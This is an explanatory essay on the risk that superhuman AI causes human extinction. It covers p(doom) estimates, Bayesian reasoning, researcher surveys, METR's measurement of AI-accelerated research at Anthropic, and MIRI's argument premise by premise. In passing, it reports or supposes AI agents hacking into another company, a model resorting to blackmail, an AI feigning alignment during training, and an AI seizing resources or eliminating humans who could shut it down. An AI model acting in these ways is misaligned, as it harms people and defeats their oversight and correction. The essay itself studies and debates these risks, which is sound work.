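# Whether AI is likely to cut humanity's future short, and what makes people take the risk seriously

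## Background: superhuman AI, extinction and degrees of belief

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. Some researchers think this will probably happen within years or decades unless governments and companies stop developing superhuman AI or greatly change how they develop it. The best known of these researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Many others in the field accept that the risk is real but think it is much lower, and some critics regard all the estimates as guesswork. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same terms to mean different things.

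### Superhuman AI, alignment and self-improvement

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Being better than people at one thing does not qualify. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing every human player, but it could play only Go. Definitions vary somewhat. MIRI means AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic and military ones. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets a lower bar in *My AI Opinions*. He counts AI as superhuman once it is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, even if different systems excel in different fields. His bar for AGI (artificial general intelligence) is lower still, requiring only that AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives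 even odds of AGI by 2034 and expects superhuman AI some years later.

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, which is separate from making it capable. MIRI points out that a system may answer an ethics test as its developers hope without having human values. Misalignment worries the pessimists most, though AI could do great harm in other ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, also covers misuse and systemic risks. In misuse, somebody deliberately uses a working system to do harm, such as making a biological weapon. In systemic risks, people hand so much of economic and public life over to AI that they gradually lose influence, although no single system has misbehaved. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that researchers do not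 yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one, as Financial Express reported in *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little human input, each generation helping to design the next. Progress could be much faster than human researchers could manage alone. MIRI expects this process to take AI past human level quickly. Alexander is much less sure. He calls the speed of the process one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, because nobody knows what happens when AI talent is plentiful but computing power is scarce. Progress could fizzle out or "go vertical".

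### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

"Doom" is a loose word for at least three outcomes. One is extinction, after which no humans remain. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, stresses in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means this literally, with "the last human drawing the last breath". Another is unrecoverable collapse, in which some people survive but civilisation falls and nobody rebuilds it. A third is disempowerment, in which humans live on, possibly in comfort, but have no power to decide what happens and no way to regain it. "Existential catastrophe" covers all three. For the pessimists, a short future is one in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its fate within years or decades.

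A catastrophe is existential if humanity can never recover from it. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic, rather than existential, if it would affect about a tenth of the world's population but humanity could eventually recover. The Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, was a catastrophe of this lesser kind. They count a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove as existential, which is an awkward case because some humans, though only a few, would still be making decisions. They discuss the collapse of civilisation briefly, citing earlier work that found a permanent collapse possible but extremely improbable. The debate over AI is mostly about extinction and disempowerment.

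A person's probability of doom can depend heavily on which outcomes count as doom, as Alexander's estimates show. He defines a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. If companies keep up their current level of safety effort, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point would want to. In the other 80% of cases, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently cuts human potential short: a partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or engineered pathogen along the way. That adds 24 percentage points (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24). He therefore gives 20% for deliberate elimination by AI and about 44% for existential catastrophe of any kind, and a newspaper could accurately report either as his probability of doom.

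### What a probability of doom leaves open

Specialists have long exchanged such figures under the shorthand "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the habit reaching lawmakers, investors and the general public in September 2026. The figures mean little unless the speaker specifies the outcome, the deadline and what the estimate assumes. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls that Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting, dealt with vague predictions by tying them to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford adds that waiting is not wholly satisfactory when the forecast is that everyone will die.

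Estimates of the risk depend heavily on the period they cover. A steady risk of 2% a year comes to about 18% over ten years and about 64% over fifty, so two people who agree about the danger can give figures that differ by more than a factor of three because they are considering different periods.

Assumptions cause more trouble, because people often leave them out when they repeat a number. An estimate may take for granted that somebody builds superhuman AI, or that development goes on without serious interference from governments. Such an estimate is conditional. An unconditional estimate also weighs the chance that the assumption fails:

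P(doom) = P(doom | unimpeded) × P(unimpeded) + P(doom | impeded) × P(impeded)

The upright bar in P(extinction | no aggressive policy response) means "given that". MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response. Suppose a reader accepts 90% on that assumption, but thinks there is a 40% chance that governments do respond aggressively and that the risk would then fall to 10%. (The last two numbers are invented.) Her unconditional estimate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, or 58%, even though she agrees with MIRI about the risk if governments don't respond aggressively.

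Some prominent estimates answer quite different questions. Asked whether humans might be gone in ten years, Soares answered "more than 50%", according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. This is well below his own institute's 90%, but the two figures don't conflict, because the question he was asked had a deadline and did not include MIRI's assumption about policy.

| Whose estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Stated assumption | Figure |
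|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Extinction | None | No aggressive near-term policy response | Above 90% |
| Soares, in Business Today | Extinction | Ten years | None | Above 50% |
| Hubinger, in Financial Express | Extinction | Ten years | None | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, as quoted by MIRI | Extinction | 20 years | None | 10% |
| Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* | First AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | None | Companies make only the safety effort that normal incentives encourage | 50% |
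| Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* | The same | None | Companies keep up their current safety effort | 20% |

Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, also said in April 2024 that he put the risk "of the existential threat" above 50%. He gave no deadline, and it is unclear whether he was including disempowerment, so we can't tell from the remark alone how it relates to his 10% figure.

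### Credence and Bayes' rule

These numbers are credences, not observed frequencies. A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 10% by looking at whether it rains on about one in ten of the days given that figure, but no such check exists for extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that these estimates, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast people meet, do not come from a validated model or method. Hinton more or less agrees. In a BBC interview that Harford cites, he called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. It would therefore be foolish to argue over the difference between 10% and 12%. A stated credence is still useful because other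 people can disagree with it precisely and there is a rule for how it should change.

The rule bears the name of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century mathematician and minister, and it is simplest with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

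odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her neighbours are away on holiday. She then notices post sticking out of their letterbox. She would expect to see that on 60% of days if they were away and on 5% if they were at home, so the likelihood ratio is 12. Multiplying her original odds of 1 to 4 by 12 gives 3 to 1, which raises her credence to 75%. If she had noticed only that their lights were off at noon, the house might still have looked deserted to her, but lights are about as likely to be off at noon whether people are home or away. The ratio would have been close to 1, and her credence should have stayed at about 20%.

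Arguments about AI often go wrong here. Suppose two people start at 1% and 50%, and agree that a new experimental result is four times as probable if AI is going to end badly. The first moves to about 4% and the second to 80%. They interpret the evidence in the same way but end up further apart, in percentage points, than they began. The rule also sharpens a complaint by Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. If a prediction of doom fits every possible observation equally well, every likelihood ratio is 1, and no evidence can count for or against it.

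Under Bayes' rule, evidence cannot change a credence of exactly zero, because zero times anything is zero. The British statistician I. J. Good, a convinced user of the rule, therefore raised his probability that God exists from zero to 0.1, so that he could learn from any new evidence. Barrat tells this story in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

### From Good's paper to December 2026

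Good was also the first to explain how machine intelligence might grow far beyond that of its makers. During the Second World War he had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control" (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good described his mechanism in 1959 and developed it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

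Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what he called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes that later writers usually leave out this condition. It contains the whole problem that researchers now call alignment. In 1998, in a biographical note for an award, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.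 His argument for the explosion still stood, but he seems to have lost confidence that the machine would be docile enough to help people control it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system would be difficult to control and could take over the world to accomplish its goals. The book did much to draw attention to existential risk from AI.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by many of the field's leading figures. It declares that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not, according to Center for AI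 Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers kept the statement short to make it easier to voice the concern and to let each worried expert see how many others shared it. Because it contains no probability, deadline or policy, someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both sign. The signatures are therefore evidence that experts take the risk seriously, but not of how large they think it is.

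As of December 2026, no AI system meets the definition of superhuman AI, but AI now does much work that until recently needed people. Companies and consumers use agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to do market research, compare insurance plans and negotiate with suppliers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The agents still make errors. AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and helped scientists design new viruses. In the summer of 2026, about 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another AI company while solving a problem. Hubinger rates the risk from the models available today as low, but he is alarmed about what their successors could do in the next decade. Those successors may come quickly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September that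 the company's internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could extend into recursive self-improvement.

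## How likely and how soon: surveys, forecasts and their limits

### What AI researchers have answered

People have polled AI researchers about the danger for more than fifty years. Around 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 British and American computer scientists and included a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming", as Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

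In their own survey, in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". That outcome got 18% on average, but answers differed a great deal among the four groups they had invited.

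| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

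Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, and people who had attended them were much more likely to reply. Those at the general intelligence conferences were a fifth of the people invited, but they supplied over two-fifths of the answers and were the most worried. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would have given an average of about 12%. That figure still assumes that the one in ten Greek researchers who replied had the same views as the rest.

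In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a far larger sample of 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The most general version of their question asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The same survey can therefore sound reassuring or alarming depending on which average is quoted. The difference between 18% in 2013 and 16.2% in 2023 doesn't show that concern fell slightly, because the earlier respondents had to assume that human-level machines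 would arrive and the later ones did not.

The researchers' answers also depended on how the question was worded. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The highest share came from a version that named humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Since more than half of the answers to that version were 10% or higher, its median must be at least 10%, double the median for the general version. Yet losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

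Respondents also tend to choose round numbers. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines far better than people were to follow human-level ones within a given time. Their drop-down menu offered every whole percentage, but all eight medians they report for the separate groups are multiples of five. If most people who think a risk is small but real write either 5% or 10%, a median can double when only a few answers change. A difference between survey medians of 5% and 10% may therefore mean very little.

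These surveys are good evidence about opinion, and they show that more than a fringe of the field is worried. They are much weaker evidence about the risk itself. AI researchers have relevant knowledge of how current systems behave, but they have never had feedback on a forecast of extinction, and their answers are too far apart to follow the true risk closely. People with broadly the same technical knowledge gave answers of 0% and 70%. Other groups disagree widely too. Kauk notes that in one forecasting tournament, the estimates of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-range questions, differed roughly tenfold. Prominent individuals' estimates run from about 10% to above 90%, partly because their deadlines and assumptions differ.

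### What language models answer

On 6 November 2026 Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word. He asked it five times at every reasoning setting each model offers. At default settings the median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers of the researchers in the 2023 survey had varied five times as much. When asked which of four causes was most likely, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers.

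The study is a useful record of what AI products tell people. Anyone who asks a chatbot this question will probably get a figure near 10%, and may conclude that experts agree on it. But the figure is hardly evidence that the risk is 10%. Developers train the models on text that includes the published surveys and much of the argument about them, then adjust how the models respond. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. If the true risk were 1% or 50%, the training text would be much the same and so, presumably, would the answers. Asking 241 models adds little evidence, because their answers share so many of the same origins.

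One of Kauk's results fits this explanation less well. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7.0% for a model costing $0.03 per million input tokens (the short chunks of text that a model processes) to 13.2% for one costing $16. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so Kauk considers whether some systems have begun to draw on knowledge of their own abilities, though he stresses that the data do not show this. Another reason for doubt is that newer models did not give higher figures than older ones at the same price, although they are generally far more capable. Extra reasoning also barely changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the range that the models gave for the risk.

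### Forecasts of when

Predicted dates are easier to test than probabilities of doom because the dates eventually arrive. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of machines that can do most human jobs, while the most-cited authors gave 2050. The median respondent put the chance of machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions at 10% within two years of that milestone and 75% within thirty. Müller and Bostrom warn that such forecasts tend to fall about 25 years ahead no matter when they are made, and in 2013, 2040 was 27 years away. They also excluded answers of "never" from their averages. Asked when human-level machines would be 90% likely, 28 of the 170 respondents chose "never", so the median of 2075 makes the group look more confident than it was.

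By 2025 many well-known people in the field were naming much nearer dates for artificial general intelligence. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane collected these:

| Who | Expected arrival of AGI | Year of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2026–2027 | 2025 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | 2027 | 2025 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2027–2029 | 2024 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2028–2030 | 2025 |
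| Elon Musk | 2029 | 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2030–2035 | 2025 |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | 2040–2050 or later | 2025 |

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane suspect that part of the spread comes from the lack of an agreed definition of AGI. Four of the seven entries come from heads of AI companies, who have a commercial reason to sound confident that the technology will arrive soon.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

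In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, published a study that was closer to a measurement than a survey or forecast. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before and, if so, how much of the increase came from using AI in its own research. This bears directly on recursive self-improvement, since a company whose AI speeds up AI research has at least the beginnings of the process.

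METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence METR could publish comes from an Anthropic index that combines its models' scores on many standard tests. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

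That number could have come out at 1.0, so it is evidence about the world in a way that a survey median is not. But it is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends heavily on models that outsiders can't use. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could still argue that the model Mythos was a single jump and the pace had not lastingly changed.

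The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that it did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez writes that a burst of hiring or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best internal model reported in informal polls that they were around 12 times as productive on average, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right about their own tasks, the company as a whole was moving only about twice as fast.

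Outsiders cannot properly check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, and it judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Even so, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its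 staff accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How one report moved the forecasts

METR's findings had their largest effect on the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its forecasters focus on a milestone they call the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought the milestone would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that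 AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

They began by working out how much AI alone was speeding up progress, and put it at 1.7 times. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce: if AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9, the result is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. They then tried several ways of projecting forward:

- A straight-line projection of "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher.
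- An exponential projection of how much faster staff say AI makes them gave mid-2028.
- A projection of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027.
- The group's own simulation gave a median of February 2027, once the forecasters had discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. Requiring the simulations also to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 gave a later date.

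Discarding simulations in this way applies Bayes' rule. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. Either events have taken an unlikely course or the model is wrong, and Lifland and colleagues accept the second explanation. They looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The speed-up may also be smaller than 1.7. The methods agree fairly well with one another, but they rely heavily on data about a single company, much of which outsiders can't see, so an error in METR's figures or in Anthropic's would affect several of them at once.

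The group's record also suggests caution. *AI 2027* depicted AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. By then Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding was late 2029, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the forecast, although the forecasters felt somewhat more confident in it. Three months later they moved it sharply. To their credit, they publish their errors and respond to evidence, but a forecast that has changed this much in a year could easily change again.

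### What an earlier date does to the risk

Estimates of the chance of doom by a fixed date rise when people expect superhuman AI sooner. Suppose a woman thinks superhuman AI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and a 20% chance of ending humanity soon after it arrives, whenever that is. Her estimate of doom within ten years is 10%. If METR's report persuades her that the chance of arrival within ten years is 90%, her estimate rises to 18%, although she has learned nothing about whether such an AI would be dangerous. If she was already certain that it would arrive eventually, her estimate without a deadline stays at 20%.

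Whether she should raise the 20% itself depends on how useful she thinks the lost time would have been. Rodriguez worries that each round of self-improvement leaves less time to check that one model is safe before it helps to build the next. Every lost year also matters to anyone who agrees with Lifland and colleagues that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They add that if a company built such a researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself.

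There are also coherent reasons to keep the 20% unchanged. If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, less time need not mean less research. METR's result doesn't settle whether it will, because it concerns well-specified tasks, and much of the work of judging whether a system is safe may not be well specified. Someone who thinks that alignment will be easy, or that researchers can learn little about it until they have advanced systems to study, would not expect a few more years of preparation to help much.

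For MIRI's leadership, timing matters mainly because governments need time to respond. An earlier date can't raise their estimate much, since it is already above 90%, but it can make an aggressive response in time less likely. The reader who gave governments a 40% chance of responding arrived at 58% overall. If the forecasts for 2027 led her to lower that chance to 20%, and she still put extinction at 90% without a response and 10% with one, her estimate would rise to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, or 74%, even though her view of how dangerous the machines would be had not changed.

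## The argument that superhuman AI would end humanity, premise by premise

MIRI's estimate of more than 90% rests on an argument rather than on surveys or forecasts, which can't show whether superhuman AI would be dangerous. The fullest version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI published a shorter version, *The Problem*, in February of that year. The book claims that if anybody uses anything like today's methods and understanding to build AI smarter than all of humanity, every human being will die. Yudkowsky and Soares were not worried about any system that existed when they wrote, and they don't say when the dangerous kind will arrive.

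The argument can be divided into five premises. First, developers are trying to build superhuman AI and will probably succeed. Second, present methods give them little control over what it will pursue. Third, most goals it might pursue leave no room for humans. Fourth, it could defeat human resistance. Fifth, nobody could correct the first serious failure.

### Whether developers will succeed

Several companies say openly that they want to build AI that can do anything a person can, and they stand to make enormous profits if they succeed. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, gives the book's other reasons for expecting them to succeed: companies could use AI to automate AI research, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones. MIRI adds that human ability would be an odd place for progress to stop. Transistors can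 switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons can fire. The birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, because a wider one would have made walking harder. Giving an AI ten times the computing power may only take ten times as many chips.

MIRI also expects AI to pass through the human range quickly, as it did in Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But Go may be unusual, since chess programs were beating amateurs in the 1960s and did not beat the world champion until 1997. The speed of this crossing hardly affects this premise, but it matters a great deal to the last one.

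Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think the whole argument is mistaken. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they expect AI to spread at the pace of earlier technologies. They divide that process into three stages, which a review on the legal website Jotwell illustrates: making a new language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion, which is slow. In an interview with the publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of paying ones, had been using its reasoning models on a given day. He doesn't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the gradual pattern. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the essay, noted in 2026 that employment and wages were still rising even for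 radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable.

Slow adoption is less of a safeguard than this suggests. A company can use AI for its own research without having any customers, and the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic happened inside the company, largely with models that outsiders couldn't use. The important step could happen while law firms are still deciding whether to subscribe. One reply to the essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that two contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them.

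### What developers can control

Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to describe how an AI behaves, not its emotions. In this sense Stockfish, the best chess program, "wants" to win, because it defends its pieces, lays traps and changes its plans when an opponent interferes with them. MIRI argues that any long, complicated task in an unpredictable world requires the same combination of flexible tactics and a fixed aim. An AI that could run a large engineering project would therefore have both, and companies are trying to build such systems because customers will pay for them.

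But nobody writes the aim into the program. Engineers make a large language model by arranging billions of numbers, called weights, in a repetitive mathematical structure. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well or scores highly on its tasks. Engineers can look at every weight and still not know how the model will behave in a new situation. According to Kraus, the book compares engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

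MIRI distinguishes two ways alignment can fail. Developers might choose a target that becomes harmful when a very capable system pursues it to the limit (a failure of outer alignment), or they might choose a good target but get a system that pursues something else (a failure of inner alignment). MIRI thinks the second problem is more basic, since choosing a target carefully is of little use if nobody can make a system pursue it. Its main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but people ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, which used to be a good sign of nutrition, and later they invented junk food. Similarly, an AI might acquire aims that match what its developers reward while it is weak and in familiar surroundings, but that stop matching if it becomes powerful or its surroundings change.

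Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that we can learn roughly nothing from evolution about how hard alignment is. Evolution could shape the brain's learning process and its rewards, but it couldn't directly adjust the values a person learned. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have made them care about. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that learns the values, and Pope presumes that network will have a concept of human values before training ends. He thinks people's taste for ice cream is easy to explain: evolution gave them brains that reward eating sugar and fat, so people who try ice cream go back for more. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AI for bad actions, but admits this isn't easy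 because they often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

Pope also objects to Yudkowsky's picture of a vast space of possible minds with humanity in one tiny corner. He says developers can reach very little of that space, because the best learning methods they have found resemble the brain's in combining a lot of prediction with a little reinforcement, and because most of the training text comes from people. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by varying only 40 quantities, although the network had nearly 30 million weights. Training may therefore produce a much narrower range of networks than the number of weights suggests. But the experiment tested only image classification, so it is weak evidence about the motives an AI might develop.

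Yudkowsky and Soares think training AIs on human data helps, but not much. In *If AIs are trained on human data...*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they compare it to asking a million typing monkeys for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which is astronomically easier but still hopeless. To predict text, a model has to learn what people mean by love and friendship, but it can learn this without caring about either, just as con artists can understand honesty very well without valuing it.

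A better reply to Pope comes from Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) lists 19 points on which he agrees with Yudkowsky and 27 on which he disagrees. One point of agreement is that a sufficiently capable AI might do well in training no matter what it wanted, because it would lose influence over the world if it did badly. If so, developers could follow Pope's advice perfectly, never reward a bad action, and still not know what the AI wanted.

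Christiano also suggests animal breeding as a better comparison than evolution, because breeders choose what they select for. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would quite likely stay friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of them kept running the breeding programme, it might break down only far beyond current human abilities. This makes the book's claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours look much too strong. But even if the odds of getting a friendly AI are good, developers have a serious problem if they can't tell it from one that is only acting friendly.

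### Parables and evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the broader complaint that the book's main chapter on misalignment contains almost no experiments, though it spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 on an invented company and its AI, Mink. They have a stake in the matter, because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The book's online supplement does list real incidents as signs of alien drives, including a model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are distinctly human. They are right, but this isn't very reassuring, because plenty of humans would be dangerous if they became far more powerful than everybody else.

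Barnett and colleagues also object to the way Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its aims, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work might be planning to poison everyone. But people trust the colleague because they have long experience of colleagues, hardly any of whom are poisoners. The cookies add little evidence, since a kind person and a poisoner might both bring them, which puts the likelihood ratio not far from 1. Nobody has any experience of superhuman AI, and the dispute is about what to believe about it before seeing how it behaves.

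Their demand for predictions is still fair, because anyone with a theory about what these training methods produce should be able to predict something about the models produced so far. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and later said their theory had been compatible with both all along.

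### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

If an AI does end up with aims that nobody intended, most of them would have nothing to do with people. MIRI argues that it would still have reason to harm them, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. People depend on air, water, sunlight and food, all of which an AI could put to other uses, and they might switch it off or build a rival with different aims. The AI would not need to hate people to harm them, just as the chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces without hatred. Even an AI too powerful for people to threaten could kill them by accident, and MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site. If the AI built self-replicating machinery fast enough, the heat and waste could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

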